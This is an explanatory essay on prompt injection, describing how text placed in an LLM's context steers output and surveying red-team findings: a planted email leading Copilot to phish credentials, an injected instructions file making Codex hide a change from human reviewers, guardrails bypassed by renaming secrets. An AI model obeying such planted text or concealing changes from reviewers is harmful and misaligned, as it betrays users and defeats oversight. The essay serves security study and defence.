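# Why whoever supplies input to a large language model can steer its output, and what that means for security

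## How input becomes output in a large language model, and who can supply it

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, computes each response from the text it is given, called the prompt, so anyone who can add to that text can affect the response. Companies that build on these models now put a great deal of text from other sources into the prompt, including web pages, emails, company documents and the output of other programs. Many people can therefore influence such a system without having an account on it or ever typing anything into it. For this reason, security staff at the chip maker Nvidia treat anyone who can get content into the prompt as a potential attacker.

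Suppose a user copies an article about productivity from a website, pastes it into an assistant and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. Below the last tip, the page's author has added a postscript asking the assistant to search the user's mailbox for social security numbers and forward the results to an outside address. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes this case. OpenAI wants the assistant to draft the summary and then ask the user whether the odd request is really theirs. It lists starting to search the mailbox as a violation. Either response is possible because the user's request and the stranger's postscript reach the model in one block of text.

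### From text to tokens and back

Software first cuts the text into tokens, units such as a word or a piece of a word, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of gpt-oss, a family of models that OpenAI publishes for anyone to run, has about 200,000 entries. The model itself is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, whose values come from training. It takes the sequence of tokens as input and returns a score for every entry in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

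p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A low T concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens. The software draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the function again on the longer sequence. The loop ends when the software draws a special token that marks the end of the response. OpenAI's developer guide for gpt-oss describes the same cycle for an application, which converts the conversation to tokens, samples until a stop token appears, and converts the new tokens back to text.

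Write c for the context, meaning all the text a model receives for one response, and θ for the weights. The probability of a response made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ is then

p(y₁…yₙ | c) = p_θ(y₁ | c) × p_θ(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × p_θ(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The weights θ change only when the provider ships a new version, so two requests to the same model with the same settings can differ only in c and in the random sampling of the output. Someone who can neither retrain the model nor alter the software around it can therefore steer its output only by changing c.

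Text can influence the output without giving an instruction. If a user asks when a report is due, a memo elsewhere in the context that gives the deadline as Friday makes the model more likely to answer "Friday", no matter who wrote the memo. Each token the model generates also affects the ones after it, so early influence carries forward. For example, a response that begins as a refusal tends to continue as one. Measurement is needed to determine how much a given sentence shifts the probabilities and whether the shift is enough to change what the system does.

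### What an application puts in the context

A chat window shows its user only a small part of c. The system prompt, which contains the application developer's instructions, usually comes at the start of c. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) distinguishes such system-level instructions, which are meant to persist across interactions, from user prompts, which express immediate requests. In its example, a system-level instruction rules out content about real public figures, and a user then asks for a homework essay about Taylor Swift. If the system-level instruction has priority, the model should refuse.

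The conversation so far comes next. A model keeps nothing between requests, so the application must resend the earlier messages each time. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long to resend in full, OpenAI's software shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts remain.

Many applications also add documents to the context. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the application searches a document store and adds what it finds before the model answers. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* describes a system that answers questions about people's favourite books. When a user asks for Jim's favourite, the application converts the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and searches a database for passages with similar vectors. It finds a line recording that Jim's favourite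 is *The Hobbit*, combines that line with the developer's instructions and the user's question, and sends the combined text to the model, which answers *The Hobbit*.

The search returns its closest match even when nothing in the store is close. Simon Willison (2025) describes an accidental example in *Prompt injection*, a series of posts on his weblog. In June 2024 another developer tested a RAG system on the documentation for Willison's software and asked it for the meaning of life. The system answered in the voice of a witty gerbil, because the nearest match in the documentation was a sample conversation in the release notes where Willison had told a model to play that character. Nobody had meant any harm or intended the text as an instruction to the chatbot.

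An agent is a system in which a model chooses and runs actions through tools over several steps. This adds a second loop around the one that generates tokens. In an example from OpenAI's gpt-oss guide, the developer's message lists a function that returns the current weather. When a user asks about San Francisco, the model generates a call to the function with the city's name, then a stop token. The application runs the function, appends the result as a new message, and runs the model again on everything so far, including the model's reasoning before the call. If the tool is a browser or mailbox instead, each pass can bring in text that a stranger wrote.

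A model's earlier output can return by other routes too. Some products store notes about a user and add them to later conversations as memory. When an agent's context fills up, many systems have the model summarise the work so far and continue from the summary, which practitioners call compaction. Willison (2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which a model in training, during a routine programming task, added to its summary a paragraph of invented instructions under which it answered to no corporation or government. OpenAI saw no difference in the model's behaviour afterwards, which shows that text can be in the context without having a visible effect. A later summary left the paragraph out.

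### Role tags and the order of authority

To distinguish these sources of text, applications label each message with a role tag, which marks it as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. In the gpt-oss format, one special token opens a message, a header names the role, and further special tokens mark where the content begins and ends. These labels are part of the same sequence as the text they label. The format has five roles, ranked from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant (the model) and tool. The developer message contains what most people call the system prompt, while the system message contains basic facts such as the current date.

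OpenAI's Model Spec divides authority more finely. Root rules come only from OpenAI, and no message can override them. System-level rules, also from OpenAI, rank second, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and "guidelines", which are defaults that hints in the conversation can override. Tool results, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some. If a developer sets up an algebra tutor and forbids it to give away solutions, the model should therefore follow that rule even when a pupil demands the full working.

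The token loop does not enforce this order. Model makers train models specifically to follow it, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) explains. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the spec as a target and acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully reflect it. Experiments suggest that tags fail partly because models can rely more on a passage's style than on its label.

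A role tag is also only as accurate as the application that assigns it. A developer may send any sequence of messages, including "assistant" messages that no model produced, and may use the user role for any data they want to supply. The user put no quotation marks around the pasted article, so its postscript sits in the user message as plain text. Under a literal reading of OpenAI's ranking, it could count as an instruction with the user's own authority. OpenAI has a separate rule for this gap, under which the model should ask before taking any consequential action when the origin of an instruction is unclear. It applies the same rule when an employee tells an assistant to follow the steps on a company wiki page that an intruder has rewritten. The employee did delegate authority to the page, but had a different text in mind.

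The scheme suits agents even less well, because they take input from more kinds of source than there are roles. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an instruction's privilege as its level of authority, based on how much the system's designer trusts its source. It points out that existing schemes have fewer than about five fixed levels and give all instructions in one type of message the same privilege. In a group chat, administrators, moderators and ordinary members all become "the user". A coding agent may take guidance from its system prompt, skill files (packaged instructions for particular tasks), tool descriptions and several layers of instruction files in a project, each of which may deserve a different degree of trust.

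### Who can write into each part

| Part of the context | Who writes it | How other people's text gets in |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, with tool descriptions | The developer and the model's provider | Tool publishers write the descriptions of their tools |
| User message | The user | The user pastes or attaches something |
| Retrieved documents | Colleagues, customers, authors of public pages | Anyone with write access to the store, or to a source that feeds it, adds text |
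| Tool results | Web page authors, email senders, contributors to code | They publish a page, send a message or change a file |
| History, memory and summaries | The user and the model | The model carries over text from earlier steps |
| Messages from other agents | Another model | Anyone who can write into that agent's context reaches this one as well |

Tool publishers are unusually well placed to steer a model's output. OpenAI puts the list of available tools and their documentation in a system or developer message, so a developer who copies in a third party's tool description without reading it gives that party's words high priority.

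*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes how outsiders can supply input to a model. An attacker can plant text on a website or in a social media post and use search engine optimisation to raise its ranking in search results. The chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could process whatever page the user had open, and the researchers found that text on the page took effect even when human readers couldn't see it. Code completion tools take in code imported from public repositories, where an attacker can also plant text. Anyone with a target's email address can send text directly, without waiting for the target to find it. Attackers can also trick people into pasting in the text themselves, or hide it in an image if the model accepts pictures. If an application has memory, a planted instruction that the model copies there can persist after the session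 ends.

Some of these writers have ordinary motives. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of an employer that uses a model to list job candidates' strengths and weaknesses from their CVs. An applicant who adds a sentence telling the model to rate them the best fit may get extra attention from the hiring staff. Colleagues can also pass such text along without knowing it. According to Willison, Håkon Måløy showed in July 2026 that hidden instructions in a document could make Microsoft's Copilot for Word alter a new document that drew on it and copy the instructions there too.

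When a model draws on a shared data store, text added by one person can affect the output that many users see. In NVIDIA's book example, an attacker can add text without breaking in, through a web form that asks people for their favourite titles. If the attacker enters a claim that everyone loves a particular book, that claim comes up when other users ask about other people. NVIDIA advises weighing the risk that "anyone who has ever had write access" to the sources can address the model directly.

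### Prompt injection and its name

Prompt injection means getting a model to act on text that should have no authority over it. Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection", according to Wikipedia. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, was told to translate a passage into French but followed a counter-instruction in the passage instead, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such tricks. The next day, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named the problem after SQL injection, an old attack on programs that build database commands by inserting a visitor's input into a prepared string. If the visitor types part of a command instead of a name, the database executes it. Developers who built on GPT-3 were assembling their prompts in the same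 way.

Databases reliably prevent injection attacks by receiving the command and the data separately. Willison hoped that model providers would offer something similar. Niel Thiart pointed out that one OpenAI editing model already accepted an instruction and an input as separate fields, and that text in the input field could still override the instruction. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that such a separation was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of language models.

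In direct prompt injection, the person typing supplies the text, and the instructions it overrides are usually the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, which Greshake and colleagues introduced in February 2023, the text arrives in a document, web page, email or tool result, and the user is often the victim. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a risk report for industry and public authorities, makes the same distinction and adds that an indirect injection can override the user's prompt as well as the system prompt.

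A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its own rules, for instance to obtain instructions for making a weapon. Willison insists on distinguishing it from prompt injection, which by his definition requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. The damage an injection can do depends on what the application can do. A translation app that starts talking like a pirate is harmless, but an assistant with access to a mailbox can leak its contents. Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap in practice, since many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can reach them. Not everyone accepts Willison's distinction. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two standard references, the OWASP list of top risks for LLM applications and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, file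 jailbreaking under prompt injection.

Willison's narrower usage is more useful to anyone choosing a defence, though the wider usage has some logic because both attacks work through the wording of the input. A filter trained on known jailbreaks may catch a request for a napalm recipe but miss a polite request to forward the latest sales figures, which is an attack only when the sender has no right to make it.

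## What security testers at Nvidia and elsewhere report

Rich Harang, Nvidia's principal security architect for AI, presented *Practical LLM Security* (Harang, 2024) at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas in August 2024. His team had helped to test and secure dozens of LLM systems, and he drew a general claim from that work: "Anyone who can provide input to the LLM can influence its output". He advised developers to count anyone who can get content into the prompt as an attacker, and to treat everything a model produces as though an attacker could have chosen it.

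### Influence and control

The claim that input can influence a model's output is weaker than the advice, and it follows almost directly from how a model generates text. One of Harang's slides, much like Goodside's examples from 2022, showed a translation request in which the passage asked for a square root instead. The model could translate the passage, calculate the square root, or do both. Whoever wrote the passage could affect the likelihood of each response but could not be sure which one the model would give.

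Nvidia had used stronger words nine months earlier. According to its *Best Practices for Securing LLM-Enabled Applications*, an attacker whose text reaches the context has "significant influence (if not outright control)" over the output. A developer can't know in advance which attempts will work, so it is sensible to plan for an attacker who controls the output, even though any single attempt may fail.

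Harang discussed only problems that the team had seen in deployed systems. He left out ethics and fairness, which he considered important but separate from security. Most of his examples are RAG applications because these were among the most common systems the team met. In these applications, text from outsiders could distort summaries, produce wrong answers and corrupt one chosen person's search results. For the last attack, the attacker only had to silently share a Google document with the victim and wait for the victim's assistant to find it.

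Some of the problems involved no hostile text. When companies connected RAG search to all their internal documents, it found confidential files whose permissions employees had set incorrectly. Harang also warned that logs can hold long extracts from private notes that a user only wanted summarised.

Harang was well placed to see such flaws. His CV lists security processes for more than 600 models, and work with Microsoft, Perplexity and Anthropic to fix flaws in products that Nvidia uses. Outside researchers rarely see a company's permissions, logs and internal designs. When the same mistake appears in systems that different teams built, one careless developer is an unlikely explanation. But the only count Harang gave was "dozens", and he did not report how many of the systems had each flaw or how many attempts failed.

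Successful attacks are also more likely than tests that find nothing to become conference talks. According to *LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare* (Marcus and Hamiel, 2025), Nathan Hamiel, who directs research at the security company Kudelski Security and leads Black Hat's AI track, learned over his career that persuading people in his trade usually takes a working exploit rather than an abstract warning. Conference talks therefore probably make attacks look more successful than they are, by an unknown amount.

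The published sources also share contributors. Harang contributed to the first version of OWASP's list of top risks for LLM applications. Kai Greshake, whose 2023 paper introduced indirect prompt injection, was on Nvidia's team by the time of Harang's talk. Agreement among the three sources is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

### The universal antipattern

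Harang returned to Black Hat in August 2025 with Becca Lynch, an offensive security researcher at Nvidia, whose job is to attack systems in order to find their flaws. Lynch and Harang (2025), in *From Prompts to Pwns*, traced their attacks to one recurring design, which they called the universal antipattern. (An antipattern is programmers' jargon for a common design that invites trouble.) It has three conditions:

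1. Untrusted input enters a system.
2. Something open to adversarial manipulation, such as an LLM, parses or alters that input.
3. The result goes to a tool or plugin, which acts on it.

One of their examples concerns Microsoft's Copilot, which can search an employee's email and documents. An outsider sends the employee an email that contains instructions for the assistant. Later the employee asks where to find payroll information, and the search retrieves the email. The assistant follows the email's instructions and asks the employee to type in their email address and password. It then offers what looks like a link to the payroll site, but clicking it sends both to the attacker's server.

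| Condition | In the payroll case | A change that would stop the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input enters | The assistant's search covers email from outside the company | Search only documents that the company itself holds and vets |
| Something open to manipulation processes it | The model reads the email together with the question and writes the answer | Use an ordinary search, which lists matching messages and does not act on what they contain |
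| A tool acts on the result | The chat window turns the model's text into a working link | Show only links from a fixed list |

Any one of these changes keeps the password from the attacker, but each has a drawback. Vetted documents can still contain text from a dishonest colleague, and an ordinary search doesn't give the employee the assistant they wanted. An assistant limited to a fixed list of links may still ask for a password or give the employee false information. Lynch and Harang advise developers to accept that remaining risk of misinformation, reduce it with citations and user education, and look for most of the other danger in the tools. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from January 2026, identifies indirect prompt injection as the primary threat to coding agents, but does not address manipulated output, which it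 classes as one of the "user-level responsibilities".

That division of labour suits a coding agent, whose worst failures are commands it runs, but it works much less well for an employer whose model summarises job applicants' CVs. A sentence planted by an applicant can do harm there without any tool running, because a person reads the summary and decides whom to hire. The antipattern is a test for harm through automated action, so a system can pass it and still give answers that a stranger has slanted.

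The third condition is broader than it seems. Lynch and Harang warn developers that they probably have more tools than they think. Their list includes logs, stored memories and the display of text in a chat window, as well as running code and controlling robots.

How far the damage can spread depends on how freely the system acts. Lynch and Harang sort applications by autonomy. At level 0, the model answers once. At level 1, the application makes a fixed chain of calls, so the developer knows the data's whole path in advance. Level 2 adds branches, so the path depends on the input, but a developer can still trace every possibility. Level 3 allows loops, so the number of possible paths grows very fast. With five tools and ten steps, an agent has 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible sequences of tool calls. In one of their demonstrations, an agent failed to install a malicious package because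 the package's name was misspelt, then corrected the spelling without being asked and tried again.

An attacker's text can keep returning in such a loop. In its coverage of the talk, SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) reports Lynch's conclusion that as long as an adversary can get data into an agent, developers must assume that "nothing downstream can be trusted". NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary*, the written version of part of the talk, recommends assuming that the attacker controls the model's output and, through it, all later events. This too is a planning assumption. In the same demonstrations, the coding tool Cursor warned its user about one planted instruction and declined to carry it out, and the testers needed a better disguised attempt to get through.

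### Old flaws and new routes to them

In *Nvidia Embraces LLMs & Commonsense Cybersecurity Strategy* (2024), a Dark Reading interview from shortly before his first talk, Harang said his field had already met many of the security problems of LLMs in other systems. The new part, he thought, was the attack surface, meaning the set of places where an attacker can get in. He said that once a developer has mapped how inputs reach the model and where its outputs go, securing such a system is "not intrinsically more difficult" than securing any other.

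He also saw an advantage for defenders. Some conventional exploits work almost every time, whereas attempts to manipulate a model are generally less reliable, partly because the software samples its output at random. That advantage shrinks when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

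1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2%, this comes to 64% after 50 attempts. An attacker who can email the whole company or keep retrying in a chat window therefore has a much better chance of success than one who sends a single email to one employee. Harang made the same point about accidental errors in the slides: with enough tries, an unlikely output will eventually appear.

Hamiel agrees that the flaws are old but is much gloomier about them. At Black Hat in 2025 he blamed their return on a generative AI industry "full of security bad practices". Michael Bargury, co-founder and chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, joked at the same conference that the 1990s were back. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, left Lynch and Harang's talk wondering whether any realistic protection existed. He and Hamiel doubt that patching can keep up, because the attack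 has too many variations, and think the best defence would be to avoid coding agents altogether.

Lynch and Harang drew a more hopeful lesson from the same attacks. In their experience, most "AI" vulnerabilities do damage only when chained to "normal" ones, such as a tool with more permissions than it needs. If so, developers can prevent most of the harm even if the model can still be manipulated. The disagreement is then about whether they can close the ordinary flaws without removing what makes the agent useful. This is difficult for a coding agent, which has to install other people's software and run code to do its job.

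In July 2025 Nvidia's testers reported a problem with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In a scenario they had built, a hostile software library wrote a file of project instructions, which Codex followed. The agent made an unrequested change and left a comment that led a second model to omit the change from its summary for human reviewers. OpenAI concluded in August that this did not significantly raise the risk, since an attacker whose library is already running can do harm without the agent, and it planned no changes. Nvidia's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* calls that assessment fair, but also sees a new dimension to the old risk of compromised software. Both positions are sound, because the attacker gained no access that the library had not already provided, but did gain help in hiding the change from reviewers who relied on the summary.

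### Filters, permissions and the tests of 2026

Bargury's main complaint, he told the 2025 audience, was that "AI guardrails are soft". He urged companies to use hard boundaries, meaning limits that no wording can get past. When his team asked Cursor for secret keys, it refused, but the team got them by calling them something innocent. Microsoft repaired a flaw that the team reported in its Copilot Studio, so the particular prompts no longer worked. Bargury expected other wordings to succeed because, he said, the products had changed since the previous year but were not better.

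Harang had reached a similar view by 2024. He considered guardrails best suited to moderating content for well-meaning users, and generally less effective as security tools. They can even leak information. He described a filter that blocked any mention of a secret project. If someone guessed the project's name wrong, the assistant replied that it knew nothing about it, but if they guessed right, it refused to discuss it, which confirmed the name.

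Hamiel instead blames people for giving AI access to everything because they expect it to do anything. He says "generative AI is over-scoped" when the same system answers questions about Shakespeare and writes company code. In his best-known demonstration, he and his colleague Nils Amiet broke into CodeRabbit, a code-review service, through a configuration file that made a conventional tool run their code. They did not have to manipulate a language model, so even a perfectly obedient one would not have prevented the break-in. The service's broad permissions then gave them the ability to change more than a million code repositories.

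Nvidia's newest statement largely sides with both men. For NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, the company's red team (staff who attack systems in order to test them) drew on six months of work with agents, from simple coding tools to assistants that run all day. When an agent proved exploitable, the team typically found the same failures:

- People who should not have been able to use the agent could do so.
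- The agent's tools could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing limited the agent's outbound network connections.
- The agent could read passwords and access keys in plain text.

A tester could have written that list before LLMs existed, which supports Harang's view that the problems are familiar. But the defences the team met most often were new. They were instructions in the system prompt to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model to judge the inputs or outputs, and the team found that attackers could routinely subvert them. Recent frontier models made manipulation harder, but "with sufficient time and expertise, nearly all of them can still be subverted". The team recommended eight controls in rough order of importance and put using stronger models, particularly as judges, last.

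The team also reported that agents ignoring unauthorised users were significantly harder to test, and that limits on network connections made attacks slower and less dependable. These admissions make the account more credible, but the post does not give the number of agents, the share that proved exploitable or the number of attempts, so "nearly all" remains an expert's impression.

In notes on the August 2026 Black Hat conference, Arent (2026) reports that Elad Meged of Novee Security broke official agent workflows from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. At the same conference, Nvidia's Bar Lanyado and Eliya Cohen presented success rates for automated attackers, each driven by a language model, against 30 test agents. They measured the share of vulnerable tools that each attacker exploited. According to Arent, the results ranged from 52.4% for a small open model to 68.2% for Claude Opus 4.5,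 and a small model that Nvidia had trained for the purpose reached 66.1%.

These percentages count only tools that already had a flaw. They measure how often an automated attacker finds and uses an existing weakness, not how common such weaknesses are in the agents that companies run. At first, the program that judged success counted an attack as successful if it made an agent print a harmless greeting, because the requested output had appeared. Lanyado and Cohen changed it to check that an attack had a real effect.

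The people cited here all sell something or work for companies that do. Nvidia makes the processors that much of the AI industry runs on, so it gains when companies adopt agents and believe they can secure them. It also makes security products. The July 2026 post names Nvidia's OpenShell as one place to confine an agent, alongside Docker and virtual machines, and Nvidia offers OpenShell with its Sentry software and BlueField-4 hardware as a platform for agent safety. The October 2025 write-up of Lynch and Harang's attacks recommends two more Nvidia tools, the garak scanner and NeMo Guardrails. Zenity and Kudelski Security sell to companies that worry about attacks, so they gain more from alarm than from reassurance. Nvidia's staff and these outside firms describe the same failures despite their different incentives, which makes their reports somewhat more credible. But all of them benefit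 from attention to AI security, and none has a commercial reason to publish a long list of systems that withstood attack.

### Whether a jailbreak is a security issue

Harang and others disagree most sharply over jailbreaks. His 2024 slides label them "Still not a security issue", though he concedes that one might see it otherwise by squinting hard. His reason follows from a remark in TechTarget's *Nvidia AI security architect discusses top threats to LLMs* (2024) that a jailbreaker gets the response he or she was trying to elicit. A user who talks a chatbot into writing an offensive poem asked for it and is the one who reads it, and no stranger has obtained anybody's data or affected anybody else's results.

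In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* (September 2025), Nvidia's red team argues against assigning CVE numbers to AI models. These numbers identify publicly known security flaws so that defenders can track and repair them. To qualify, a flaw must be a weakness in a product that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. In the team's view, a model that responds to a jailbreak is working as designed, since it applies its weights to the input as always. Every model is open to such attacks, so assigning a CVE number to one would not help its users decide what to fix. The team therefore locates the flaw in the application that failed to detect the hostile request or limit its effect. It makes one possible exception, for a model deliberately trained to contain a hidden backdoor, because that flaw is specific to a particular set of weights.

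There is also a practical reason to rank jailbreaks low. Blue41, a group at the Belgian university KU Leuven, points out that malicious actors favour the easiest method. Someone who wants a model without safety rules may find it easier to retrain an existing one than to search for a prompt that gets past the rules.

Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, compares a jailbreak to an authentication bypass, in which an attacker gets a system to ignore its own security policy. On this view, a model's rule is a security control, and defeating it is a breach no matter who reads the output. The comparison is strongest when the rule protects people outside the conversation. If a model can help users break into computers but has a rule against it, the victims of a jailbreak would be the owners of those computers.

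In June 2026 the US government acted on a concern of this kind with a decision that shut down Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Kahn (2026), in *Fix this code*, reported that a jailbreak found by Amazon researchers lay behind the decision. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, examined the jailbreak and found it easy to perform, but argued that the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk that attackers would use the technique. Willison (2026) agreed with her that the resulting export control harmed American cyber defence. He thought the supposed jailbreak was little more than a request for ordinary bug fixes, which coding models exist to make, and that security flaws are the most important bugs for them to fix. The episode shows that a government can treat a jailbreak as a matter of national security, but it does not settle whether the government was right to do so.

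Harang was talking about the security of an application and its users, while the government was concerned with what a capable model might do to everyone else. But some cases from Nvidia's own tests in 2026 are hard to exclude even on Harang's terms. The red team found several agents that held individual employees' credentials and would talk to any authorised user of the company's internal network. Testers who claimed to be administrators or to be fixing a fault regularly got agents to do as they asked. They did this through conversation alone, without a planted document or a third party, and in several cases they could obtain someone else's credentials this way.

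## Why the design of language models gives input so much power

Harang based his rule, that anyone who can supply input can influence the output, on the systems his team had tested. Theorists have asked how much of it holds for every LLM, whatever application it is used in. Part of the answer follows directly from the formula for the model's output, and the rest comes from mathematical results that require stronger assumptions.

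### One sequence and one formula

Write s for the developer's instructions and d for text from outside. When these make up the context, the probability of a response y is

p_θ(y | s ‖ d)

where ‖ joins the two texts into one. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes prompt injection in much the same notation and notes that nothing prevents an adversary from placing instructions in d. The function takes a single sequence of tokens, and the boundary between s and d is in the formula only because a person wrote it there.

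Suppose a context reads "Translate the passage into French. Leave the prices in dollars." The developer may have written both sentences, or a stranger may have written the second. The tokens are the same either way, so however the model is trained, it assigns each possible response the same probability in both cases.

Adding a role tag to a stranger's sentence changes the input sequence, so training can teach the model to respond differently. But the tag only shifts the probabilities of output tokens, as any other token does, and the formula for those probabilities has no step that removes the effect of a sentence with a low-priority role.

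Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, trace how the two sources mix inside a transformer, the design behind most LLMs. A transformer represents each token as a vector and repeatedly updates the vectors with information from other positions, a step called attention. At the position where the model is about to produce a token, the update is a weighted sum, which one can split by source:

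Σ_{j in s} aⱼvⱼ + Σ_{j in d} aⱼvⱼ

Here vⱼ is the information from token j and aⱼ is its weight. The model's next step receives only the total. Setting every weight on d to zero would remove the stranger's influence, but then the model could not translate the passage.

A token also starts out with the same vector whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues compared four public collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages. Depending on the model's vocabulary, 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the messages. If both sources are equally likely, the best possible guess about where a token came from is wrong with probability

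½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sources use every token equally often and 1 when they share none. Their figures for overlap imply an error rate of 26% to 27% from a single token.

A whole passage gives a model much more evidence about its source. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, a measure of the gap between typical system prompts and typical chat messages rose from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last. Pant and colleagues interpret the fall as a failure to keep the sources apart, but the gap was still larger at the last layer than at the first. The two kinds of text also differ in subject and style, so the test doesn't show whether the model can tell who wrote a given sentence.

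They want decisions such as refusing a request, calling a tool or writing to memory to depend on what the outside text means and never on how it is phrased or encoded. Their main theorem is that no mechanism inside the shared calculation can guarantee this. A request can be phrased in endless ways, but training covers only a finite number of them, and nothing in the design ensures that the right decision carries over to the rest.

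Pant and colleagues conclude that perfect prevention is impossible, which is more than their proof supports. A model that refused every request would meet their requirement, and a useful model might too, though no finite set of tests could confirm that it did. In their experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused the harmful request under all five attack techniques, and the injected text changed only the length and wording of the replies.

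### The comparison with SQL injection

Databases prevent SQL injection with the parameterised query. To look up a customer, an application sends the database a command with a gap in it:

SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = ?

The database parses this command, working out what operations to perform, before it uses anything the visitor typed. It then puts the visitor's entry in the gap as a value and compares it with the stored names. If the entry contains SQL, the database searches for a customer with that text as a name and finds no match.

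The method works because SQL has a grammar that separates commands from values, and because the database can compare two names without interpreting either. An LLM has no parsing stage that fixes the commands. A placeholder in a prompt template only determines where the software pastes the outside text. To summarise an email, the model must process the email's meaning, and it does so with the same weights that process the instruction to summarise.

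At Black Hat in 2025, as SC Media paraphrased her, Lynch said that many if not all LLMs have trouble distinguishing prompts from data, which makes it easy to carry out the AI equivalent of SQL injection. Four months later David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Inside an LLM, he wrote, "there is only ever 'next token'". Many of his colleagues with web security experience assumed the two problems were alike, and he feared they would expect a similar fix.

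David C prefers to call an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he doubts that they can ever fully repair an LLM. He advises them to make attacks less likely and less harmful, and to consider not using an LLM where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

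Lynch and David C disagree less than they seem to, because she was describing how an attack gets in and he was describing how likely a fix is. Harang's advice to treat all output as though an attacker could have chosen it is also close to David C's. The comparison with SQL injection misleads only people who infer from it that LLMs must have an equivalent of the parameterised query.

Pant and colleagues draw a different parallel, with buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data overruns its space in a computer's memory and the computer runs it as code. Engineers needed about three decades of layered defences to contain these attacks. One defence, which the chip maker AMD introduced in 2003, lets a processor mark regions of memory as not executable. Pant and colleagues hope for something similar in LLMs and point to ASIDE, a design that gives instruction tokens and data tokens different vectors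 from the first layer on.

The parallel is imperfect because ordinary programs rarely need to run the text they read, whereas people often ask an assistant to act on what it reads. In OpenAI's case of the rewritten wiki page, an unforgeable label would show where the text came from, but not which steps the employee meant to authorise.

### How a long prompt can bring out a rare behaviour

Model makers train their models to avoid harmful responses, and one might expect a behaviour that training has made extremely rare to be out of an attacker's reach. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give conditions under which it is not. They treat the model as a mixture of two text generators:

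P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model receives any prompt. A prompt changes the weights, much as evidence changes a belief:

odds of P₋ after the prompt = α / (1 − α) × P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)

A prompt that is much more typical of the bad component than of the good one therefore moves the model towards bad behaviour. Suppose α is 1 in 1,000 and each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely under P₋ as under P₊. The odds in favour of the bad component then double with every sentence.

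| Sentences in the prompt | Odds, bad to good | Weight of the bad component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 to 999 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 999 | 51% |
| 15 | 32,768 to 999 | 97% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 to 999 | 99.9% |

If further training cut α a thousandfold, to one in a million, the attacker would need twenty sentences instead of ten to bring the bad component to 51%.

The theorem states this in general terms. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and suppose that P₋ never scores above some negative number γ on average. A prompt then exists that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is at most about

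(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

where β measures how strongly an average sentence from P₋ favours P₋ over P₊. In the toy case β is log 2, and with ε at 0.1 the formula gives 16 sentences.

Several common precautions force the attacker to write a longer prompt but don't prevent the attack. If the developer adds a system prompt that encourages good behaviour, the attacker's text must grow in proportion to its length. In a conversation, each refusal counts as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to outweigh the model's replies as well. If the application generates n responses and keeps the best, the formula gains a log n term, which adds four sentences to the toy case when n is 16.

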